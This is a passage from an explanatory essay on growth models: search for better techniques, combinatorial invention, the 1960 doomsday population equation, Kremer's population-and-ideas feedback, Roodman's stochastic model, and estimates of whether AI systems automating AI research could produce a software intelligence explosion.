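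The model also explains why companies pay for more and more research per patent. In a growing economy, a better technique applies to more goods, so the value of each patent rises as fast as the cost of finding it. Without growth in population or skills, people would eventually stop doing research and productivity would stop rising.

The model matched the amount of research less well. When Kortum set its parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, it predicted more research than people actually did. He could fit the amount of research with other parameters, but then industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

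### Can search produce a φ near 1?

The estimate for chips, a φ of about 0.8, would require a β of 0.2. With such a thick tail, half of all new bests would be at least 32 times as good as the technique they replaced. The growth in transistor density from 1971 to 2014 would have come from about three inventions, but chips actually improved in many smaller steps.

The model could fit this record if density is the product of several parts, such as the light source, the lenses and the chemicals, and engineers search for improvements in each part separately. With ten parts, each with a β of 2, the product grows as n^(10/2), or n⁵, which also gives a φ of 0.8. The individual improvements would be much smaller and more frequent. Kurzweil's observation that independent innovations multiply could explain why φ is unusually high for chips, but it doesn't raise φ to 1.

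A φ of exactly 1, as in Romer's and Kurzweil's equations, requires a far thicker tail. Constant research must make ln W rise in proportion to n, and Jones shows that this happens if the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/ln x. At least half of the draws that beat the previous best would then equal or exceed its square. If techniques were already 100 times as productive as at the start, the next improvement would have an even chance of making them at least 10,000 times as productive as at the start.

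If research grows exponentially, this distribution gives Kurzweil's double exponential. Jones presents it as an illustration, not a realistic model, partly because it implies that companies differ in size much more than they actually do. Kurzweil's equation is therefore hard to justify as search through a fixed set of possibilities. It needs some way for each discovery to improve the possibilities that remain.

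### More combinations than anyone can test

New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If each of K ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^K possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, 30 give a billion, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, argued that even when possibilities multiply this rapidly, growth depends on the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. He modelled the production of ideas on an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones. The number of possible crosses soon exceeds what the station can grow and evaluate.

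For example, a laboratory that can test a million recipes a year needs about one year to test every combination of 20 ingredients, and about a thousand years for 30 ingredients. Inventing the ten extra ingredients does not help the laboratory test recipes any faster. Jones notes that in this case the number of combinations has essentially no effect on the growth rate. He found this disappointing and looked for a model in which combinations matter more.

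### How the logarithm cancels the exponential

Jones supposes that researchers can evaluate all the recipes that their ingredients allow, and that only the best recipe counts. The quality of each recipe is a draw from an exponential or similarly thin tail. The best of n draws is then about ln n, and with n = 2^K,

W ≈ ln(2^K) = K ln 2 ≈ 0.69K

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, but the expected quality of the best recipe found by search grows only with the logarithm of that number. Each new ingredient therefore raises that expected quality by the same 0.69 units.

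| Ingredients, K | Recipes, 2^K | Best, exponential tail | Best, Pareto tail with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 57 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 | 1,800 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 | 1.9 million |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 56.0 | 2 trillion |

Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients according to his earlier equation, dK/dt = αN^λK^φ, with φ below 1. If research input N grows at the rate g, K and W both eventually grow at the rate λg/(1 − φ). Combining ingredients makes up for the thin tail, so growth is steady and exponential, as before, and still depends on a growing number of researchers.

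The outcome depends on how thick the tail is. The next table compares exponential growth in the number of draws, as in Kortum's model, with 2^K draws, where K grows exponentially.

| Upper tail | Best of n draws grows as | W when n grows exponentially | W when n = 2^K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | approaches a maximum | levels off | levels off |
| Normal (bell curve) | √(ln n) | grows as √t | exponential, at half the rate of K |
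| Exponential | ln n | grows in a straight line | exponential |
| Lognormal | exp(√(2 ln n)) | slower than exponential | double-exponential |
| Pareto | n^(1/β) | exponential | double-exponential |

Kurzweil's curve can therefore also come from combining ingredients, if researchers can evaluate every combination and the distribution of quality has a thick enough tail. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, is sufficient, so the tail does not need to be Pareto.

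Here too, the growth law depends on the measure. If the number of calculations per second is lognormal, its logarithm is normal, so the same search gives double-exponential growth in calculations per second and exponential growth in the logarithm.

### Can researchers evaluate every recipe?

Weitzman and Jones differ mainly over how much effort testing takes. If every test takes the same effort and research grows by 4 percent a year, the number of recipes that researchers can test doubles every 17 years. Each new ingredient also doubles the number of possible combinations, so researchers could cover only one more ingredient every 17 years. With an exponential tail, W would grow only linearly.

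Jones's model requires much faster testing. If the number of ingredients, K, is 50 and grows by 2 percent a year, researchers add about one ingredient a year, so the number of recipes doubles every year. After 35 years, K reaches 100 and the number of recipes doubles every six months. The average effort needed to evaluate a recipe must keep falling almost as fast as the number of recipes grows.

Jones replies that experts can dismiss most combinations immediately. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared most of them to chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Jones also points out that the number of recipes that beat all earlier ones grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients added, so each researcher has to study only a few recipes carefully.

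This is a reasonable description of expertise, but it assumes that experts can recognise a promising recipe without testing the others. In the model, each recipe's quality is independent of the others, so earlier tests don't help researchers choose which recipe to try next. Real recipes that share ingredients probably have similar qualities. In the extreme case, each ingredient raises or lowers quality by a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the recipe. Researchers could then find the best of all 2^K recipes with about K tests, and its quality would still tend to grow in proportion to K. Jones leaves such correlations for later work, but his result may depend on them.

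### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that people, or nature, could make next from what already exists. Kauffman and several colleagues have turned this idea into an equation in which combinations of existing things add directly to the stock. If M is the number of different things at time t, and nothing disappears, then

M(t+1) = M(t) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …

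Each α is the probability that a combination of that size succeeds. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens if every combination succeeds. Two things can form one pair, which brings the total to three. Those three can form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. The next totals are 127 and about 10³⁸.

With lower probabilities, growth is slow for a long time and then explosive. If one combination in 10,000 succeeds, a stock that starts with two things takes about 7,800 steps to pass ten billion, while one that starts with ten takes 20. Growth speeds up because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, which at least halves the wait for the next one.

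If larger combinations are less likely to succeed, the explosion is delayed but not prevented. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) studied a version in which innovations arrive at random times. They proved that if nothing goes extinct, the stock is certain to become infinite in finite time. In one of their examples, the stock starts at ten, and each additional component makes success a hundred times less likely. The explosion comes after about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

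Even if only pairs can succeed, the number of pairs is M(M − 1)/2, so growth is roughly proportional to M² and is hyperbolic.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. The model allows combinations of at most four goods and keeps the success probabilities constant. In it, people's tinkering with the goods they have is sure to produce a takeoff eventually, without any special cause in eighteenth-century England. With 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the year 1, the simulated world economy stagnates for centuries and then takes off at about the time of the Industrial Revolution.

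This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because they chose the parameters to fit the record of world output and took population growth from historical data. Many accelerating processes would produce a similar curve. Cortês and colleagues also find that the curve shows almost no sign of the coming explosion. In one variant, improvements to single objects make the stock grow by 1 percent per step, while only one in a million combinations succeeds. Growth looks perfectly exponential until about step 210, when combinations suddenly begin to dominate growth.

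### Kurzweil's C^W with and without search

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) show in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that if combinations of every size are equally likely to succeed, the continuous form of the equation makes growth proportional to 2^M. With C = 2, this is the equation dW/dt = C^W, which Kurzweil considered and rejected. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the time of its singularity, starting from W = 0, as t = 1/ln C, which is about 1.44 units of time for C = 2.

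In Kortum's and Jones's models, researchers search for the best technique, and the chance that a combination is an improvement falls as the existing techniques get better. The adjacent-possible equation explodes because it lacks this effect. Koppl and colleagues count only goods that increase value, but they keep the chance of success constant.

Adding this filter to Kurzweil's equation shows how much it matters. Suppose that researchers make C^W draws a year from an exponential tail. The chance that a draw beats the current best is e^(−W), and a new best adds 1 to W on average, so

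dW/dt = C^W e^(−W) = (C/e)^W

If C equals e, the two exponentials cancel and W rises in a straight line. If C is 2, growth slows. If C is 3, a singularity still occurs, but after 10.1 units of time instead of 0.9.

Search therefore doesn't always prevent an explosion. When better recipes speed up the discovery of ingredients, the outcome depends on exactly how quickly new combinations multiply and how thin the tail is. Jones's model avoids this sensitivity because it leaves out that feedback. With the feedback and a Pareto tail, the filter divides C^W only by a power of W, so growth becomes infinite in finite time for any C above 1.

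The filter can also be too strict, because a new tool can be a useful ingredient even if it isn't the best at anything, and different purposes have different best tools. The adjacent-possible equation goes to the other extreme and treats every success as equally useful for future inventions. Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting growth by the number of inventors available to generate and test combinations, which would bring the equation closer to Weitzman's model, but they leave this for future work.

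### Evidence from patents

The search models make different predictions about how many new ideas must beat the current best each year to keep growth steady. In Kortum's model, a constant number is enough, because each one is a large percentage improvement. In Jones's model, the percentage improvements shrink, so their number must grow exponentially.

Kortum's prediction fitted the data he had. Americans received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, including 186,000 to US inventors. According to Jones, if each patent still brought the same percentage improvement, an increase of this size would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, and growth has not risen that much.

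Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which people would probably have applied for with or without those changes. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it changed little between 1950 and 1980. From 1950 to 2002 it grew by 3.9 percent a year, or 2.0 percent without computers and electronics. Between 1950 and 1990, before much of the legal change took effect, patenting increased in 121 of 129 fields of technology.

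These figures favour Jones's thin tail, but a thin tail also implies that as improvements get proportionally smaller, the best producer's lead over the second best should shrink towards nothing, and profit margins should shrink with it. Jones acknowledges that this does not match the facts. A Pareto tail explains lasting differences between companies much more easily.

Patent data give good evidence that inventors combine existing technologies. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of US patents based on a new combination rose from 50 percent in the nineteenth century to over 75 percent in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

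It is harder to show that the *number* of possible combinations drives growth. Bellina and colleagues compare US patents with the codes that the patent office uses to classify technologies. Until 1980, the number of codes grew linearly while the number of patents grew exponentially, so patents rose exponentially with codes, as their combinatorial model predicts. But anything that grows exponentially over time also grows exponentially when plotted against something that grows linearly, so the same graph would result if patents and codes were unrelated.

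If the codes did represent ingredients, their linear growth would also conflict with Jones's model, which needs the number of ingredients, K, to grow exponentially. When K grows linearly, 2^K grows only exponentially, and steady productivity growth would again require a Pareto tail. But the codes are probably too broad for this test, since one code can cover many ingredients.

### What AI could change about search

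AI's most direct effect would be to increase the number of draws. Suppose AI systems let researchers try a thousand times as many techniques, raising the total from 100,000 to 100 million. The best technique would become about 32 times as good with a Pareto tail and a β of 2. With an exponential tail it would rise from 12.1 to 19.0, a gain of 57 percent, and with a bounded distribution it would barely improve. After a single such increase, growth in Kortum's model would eventually return to its old rate, g/β.

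Better-directed search can have the same effect. If an AI system can rule out 99 percent of candidates without a test and never discards the best one, each test is worth 100 random draws, which again multiplies n by a constant. To change the long-run growth rate, the system would have to keep getting better at ruling out candidates. Jones's model requires this kind of continuing improvement, so AI might make his assumption about testing more realistic. If the tail were lognormal or Pareto, growth would be double-exponential for as long as the improvement lasted.

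AI could also change the distribution. Kortum suggests that successful research might create general knowledge that makes undiscovered techniques better too. With a Pareto tail and a β of 2, φ is −1 if the distribution stays fixed, 0 if the quality of all future draws rises in proportion to the square root of W, and 1 if it rises in proportion to W. In the last case, growing research produces Kurzweil's double exponential. An AI system that doubled the quality of every future draw just once would eventually double W, but φ would stay the same.

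The need for testing may limit all of these gains. If a new technique takes one day to design and nine days to test, an AI system that made design instantaneous would increase the number of draws by only 11 percent. If design took nine days and testing one, the same system would increase it tenfold. The benefit should be largest where a computer can do the testing, as when the goal is to make a program run faster. A plant breeder with a million promising crosses would still need land to grow them on and a season to see how they turn out.

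## Population, ideas and the doomsday equation of 1960

For most of history, new ideas came only from people, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. Population and knowledge could therefore speed up each other's growth, much as computers and knowledge do in Kurzweil's account. The best-known equation for this loop dates from 1960 and has its singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

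### The argument from cooperation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with the usual equations of population biology. If births and deaths per individual stay constant, a population grows exponentially. In a limited space, its members compete for food and attract predators, so biologists usually assume that the growth rate falls as numbers rise. This gives an S-curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well.

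The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate. People can form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at averting dangers and producing what it needs. The growth rate would then rise with the population, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

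Here a and k are positive constants, and a smaller k means stronger feedback. The power of N is always above 1, so the equation has a singularity. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the singularity and K depends on a and k.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit gave

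- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The paper had proposed a weak dependence on population, but a k so close to 1 means that the growth rate rose almost in proportion to population. Each doubling then takes about half the time left before t₀.

Each doubling of the population takes about 130 billion person-years. A population of a few million needs tens of thousands of years to accumulate that total, while one of a few billion needs only decades. The physicist Brandon Carter makes a similar point in *Doomsday Revisited* (2022), where each doubling involves very roughly ten billion people.

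The prediction had a margin of error of five and a half years, and its exact day, 13 November, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, says that this was von Foerster's birthday.

The equation itself was a serious piece of curve-fitting. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the equation and the evidence of their time, Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the equation gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

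The paper proposed avoiding infinite population with a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady that would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls from conversations with von Foerster that the paper was tongue-in-cheek but meant to make people curb population growth before the planet's limits did. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when answering critical letters.

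### The forecast and the outcome

The table compares the formula with the recorded population. The figures up to 1990 are from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the 2026 figure is from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Growth is the average yearly rate over the following decade.

| Year | Recorded, billions | Formula, billions | Recorded growth | Formula's growth |
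|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 205 on 1 January | – | – |

For more than thirty years, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the singularity. MacEachern likewise told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993.

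The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in total population. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was well below the rate the formula predicted. But population had been about 10 percent above the formula's curve, so the total took more than a decade to fall below it, and anyone checking only the total would have missed the change in growth.

The phrase "squeezed to death" refers to the crowding that the formula predicts in the last year of the forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that under the formula the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. One day before the singularity, the formula gives 62 trillion people, each with about two square metres of land.

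On the eve of the doomsday date, the mathematician Sarah Hart described what had happened instead as "merely exponential growth". Hart (2026), in *News just in*, says that population reached two, four and eight billion in 1926, 1974 and 2022. Both doublings took 48 years, whereas on a hyperbola the second would have taken half as long as the first. Women had five children on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now.

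Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which named almost exactly the family size that people have since adopted. Von Foerster expected that reaching it would take deliberate control, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families.

### More people, more ideas

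Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain how a larger population raises its own growth rate. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until there is only just enough food. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that more people means more inventors, and that everyone can use an invention once one person has made it.

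Suppose that output depends on technology, W, on the number of people, N, and on a fixed amount of land. If land's share of income is α, and we set the amount of land to 1,

output = W N^(1−α)

Income per person is then W/N^α. It falls as more people crowd onto the same land. If population always adjusts until income is at subsistence, W/N^α stays constant, so

N varies as W^(1/α)

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share, α, because landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half of the crop. With α = 1/3, population varies as the cube of technology, W, so doubling W lets the land support eight times as many people.

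In Kremer's simplest version, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and each invention raises W by a fixed percentage. This is Romer's equation with the whole population counted as researchers, so the growth rate of W is proportional to N. Population grows 1/α times as fast as W, so its growth rate is also proportional to N, which is the equation of 1960 with k = 1.

The loop can produce a singularity even with weaker returns to knowledge. Under the general rule for research input that rises with knowledge, a singularity requires only that λ/α + φ be above 1. With α = 1/3 and λ = 1, any φ above −2 is enough.

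If φ is −1, for example, each researcher adds knowledge half as fast once W has doubled. The population is then eight times as large, so together people add knowledge four times as fast. The next doubling of W requires twice as large a gain, so it takes half as long as the last. If φ is −2, the larger population adds knowledge only twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential.

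This reconciles accelerating population with ideas that get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern US economy corresponds to a φ of about −2.1, slightly above the −2.4 implied by average growth rates. Either value would fall just short of the threshold, but the threshold drops if people also accumulate machines, because land's share, α, is then smaller. With α = 0.1, a singularity needs only a φ above −9.

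Kremer combined the historical record with modern growth to estimate both exponents. If the population growth rate was proportional to population in the past, and productivity now grows by 2 percent a year while population grows by 1 percent, then φ is 0.4 and λ is 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. These estimates are rough because they treat recent growth as a steady state.

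The model applies to the world as a whole, or to regions isolated from one another. It does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use inventions from everywhere.

### Does growth rise with population?

Kremer assembled world population estimates for 37 periods, starting a million years ago, and compared each period's growth rate with the population at its start. The annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the theory predicts. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

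When Kremer estimated the power of N from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weights and on whether he included the years after 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution. All of them imply a singularity if the law is a power law.

Double-exponential growth would also accelerate. Kremer reports that a growth rate rising exponentially with the date can "drive out" population as the explanation, if the rate of increase is chosen to fit. Like Kurzweil's growing budget for computers, a growth rate that rises this way produces double-exponential growth, in this case of population. Kremer objected to this alternative because few economic variables grew exponentially over the whole period.

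The early figures are a stronger objection, because a schedule that matches growth in the year 1 and in 1960 implies that growth around 5000 BC was thousands of times slower than Kremer estimated.

The model that Kremer adapted, published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988, also produces double exponentials. In Lee's model, the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that its solutions have no singularity and that Kremer's version brought the singularity back.

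A single logarithmic equation like Kurzweil's fits population poorly. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, population rose about 40-fold and its yearly growth rate rose by 0.05 percentage points. From then until 1960, population rose only 18-fold, so under a logarithmic law the growth rate should have risen by less. The actual increase was nearly 40 times the earlier one.

### Regions cut off by the sea

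Population and its growth rate both rose over time, so a third factor could have driven both. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been cut off from one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster.

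The table shows estimated population densities around 1500, when contact was just resuming. Kremer chose the productivity of research to match the Old World, so only the other three predictions test the model.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
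| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and farming, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

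The ranking is good evidence that size mattered, but weaker evidence that the number of inventors was the reason, because a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The quantitative prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, although Kremer raises it to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

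### How the loop opened

The acceleration depended on better technology increasing population rather than income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries before the industrial era. Countries with more productive land or earlier farming had denser populations, but not noticeably higher incomes.

However, there is a limit to how fast a population can grow. No large population has sustained natural growth much above 4 percent a year, but the 1960 formula gives growth above that rate from 2002 onward. In the full version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves too fast for population growth to keep up, so income per person rises. Population growth increases with income at first, but at higher incomes people have fewer children.

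Kremer lists several possible reasons for smaller families: parents give up more income for time spent on children when wages are higher, they invest more in each child's education, and women's time becomes more valuable. The shift to smaller families after death rates fall is called the demographic transition. Its timing varied between countries, but the growth rate of world population peaked at only about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, six decades before the predicted singularity.

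After the transition, better technology no longer produces more researchers. W no longer raises N, so the growth of W depends on whatever else does. With φ below 1, progress slows towards zero if population stops growing, unless the share of people doing research keeps rising or something else, such as AI systems, replaces people in the feedback loop.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the demographic transition to explain why world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Population grew as economies became richer, until the transition ended that link.

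*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) also places the change at about 1970. Its equation makes the growth rate an exponential function of population, with a constant in the exponent that is positive before that date and negative after it. The constant can change from period to period, so the equation describes the transition but does not explain it.

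Their results illustrate that a good fit is weak evidence for a singularity. Their equation reaches infinity in 2053 when extended beyond the data, but from 1929 to 1978 it roughly agrees with a curve of the form exp(t^1.52), which never becomes infinite.

### One curve or several exponentials?

The early data may be too poor to establish a single law. Kremer's main source puts world population at 7 million in 4000 BC, while another data set he tested puts it at 86.5 million. For the first thousand years AD, the main source shows population rising from 170 to 265 million. A third data set shows it rising from 300 to 310 million, a growth rate about one thirteenth as high.

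Kremer found that growth rose with population in every data set. He argued that random errors make this pattern harder to find, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. His main source was compiled by people who, if anything, believed that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, so they had no reason to draw a smooth acceleration.

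Even so, his table fits a smooth acceleration badly before modern times. In 5000 BC, when there were only 5 million people, the population grew about 13 times as fast as his regression line implies. Between 1000 and 500 BC, it grew by 0.14 percent a year, starting from 50 million people. Growth was slower for most of the next 1,500 years and exceeded that rate only after the year 1000, when there were over five times as many people.

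One would expect separate growth modes to produce a burst of growth followed by a lull. Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output is a sum of exponentials, in which hunting, farming and industry each grow at a constant rate and a faster mode overtakes a slower one after starting from a much smaller base. As with splicing in the record of computing, this can produce acceleration without any feedback between population and ideas.

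Roodman notes that Hanson's model can still lead to very fast growth. Extending the pattern of past modes gives a next mode in which output doubles in days. If ever faster modes kept arriving, there would be a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential. But three past modes provide little evidence about when another would come or how fast it would be.

Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed case against Kremer's pattern in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined several sets of estimates, including recent archaeological ones, and found little evidence that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. The growth rate clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel considers the evidence for earlier periods too weak to show any trend with confidence.

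Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that proportionality between the growth rate and output is the wrong test. If the growth rate rises as output to the power B, projecting the law forward gives a singularity for any positive B. Garfinkel may have shown that B is not 1, which would count against Kremer's simplest model, but the answer to the title's question depends on whether B is above 0.

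That is correct for power laws, but it does not answer the objection that a single jump in growth around 1800 could produce a positive B in a fit to the whole record. Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating pattern to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for that pattern.

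### Roodman's random histories

Roodman's own estimate comes from a model that treats history as partly a matter of luck. Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to each period. In reality, shocks carry forward, because an epidemic that delays an invention also slows the growth that the invention would have caused. Roodman therefore lets random shocks enter at every moment. If Y is world output, then, informally,

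growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

The constant s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ covers losses such as machines wearing out. The model predicts a range of possible outputs at each date.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data on world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the feedback term, sY^B, by 46 percent. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047, and the probability that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

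That tiny probability assumes that the equation will keep holding. The chance that it will not is much larger, as the 1960 equation shows. Recent growth already suggests that it will not, since world output grew more slowly in 2019 than in 2000.

Most of the historical observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is too close a fit. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of them would fall in that range. The early record may be smoother than history was, because compilers filled gaps between a few rough estimates.

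Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It might accelerate greatly, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys the natural resources it depends on. In a related simulation without random shocks, a difference of 0.3 percent in the starting stocks of technology and capital determines whether an economy declines into poverty or takes off around 1800.

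He also questions whether the demographic transition fully explains steady growth. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. A possible explanation is that the share of people doing research rose, so research input grew much faster than population. That share cannot rise forever, so if this explanation is right, the steady growth is temporary.

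Roodman's equation, like the one of 1960, contains only powers. Fitting it to the data can rule out a constant growth rate for the whole record, but not a law that matched the equation up to 2019 and then switched to Y ln Y, which has no singularity.

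## AI systems as the researchers

The loop between population and ideas weakened when richer people chose to have fewer children. AI systems could restore it, because the number of AI systems that can do research depends on hardware and software. If a new version of a program does the same work with half the computation, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. If those copies do AI research, they can find the next improvement sooner.

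### The software loop

Let W now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research labour that one unit of computing hardware supplies, and let C be the amount of hardware. If AI systems do all the research, the research input is N = CW. The idea production function becomes

dW/dt = δC^λ W^(λ+φ)

With C fixed, research input rises in proportion to W, as in the earlier case, so growth accelerates to a singularity if r is above 1. Researchers call self-sustaining acceleration without hardware growth a software intelligence explosion. Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec made the same substitution long before economists applied it to AI research.

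Kurzweil's loop is a special case of this model. Earlier, N stood for his spending on computers, and φ was 1. If N instead stands for the computation that the money buys, which is spending times W, one factor of W moves into N. Then λ = 1, φ = 0 and r is exactly 1, with spending replacing C. If r is above 1, growth accelerates without the scheduled rise in spending that his double exponential needs. If r is below 1, even exponentially growing hardware eventually gives only exponential growth, at r/(1 − r) times the hardware's growth rate.

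The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On research tasks that would take a person a working day, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

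Ord calls growth in the number of AI copies, rather than in their intelligence, a "labour explosion". Software improvements can also make training more efficient, so that the same hardware produces a more capable system. Chan and colleagues show that the equation still holds if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these efficiency gains, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. The distinction also affects existing estimates of r for AI, which mostly use the efficiency of training, while the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running a trained model.

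### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI, measuring research input by the number of published papers and output by growth in software efficiency. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

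Papers are a poor measure of input because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Giving computing a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, yields an r of about 0.96.

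This method has the opposite problem, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI learned from. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that hardware grew rapidly throughout the period, and some apparent gains from software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, helps a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. If software gains did depend on hardware growth, r would be lower with hardware fixed than the historical figures suggest.

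### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01. The growth rate of W is then proportional to W^0.39. Each time W doubles, the growth rate rises by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They start from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as it is today about 17 months after full automation.

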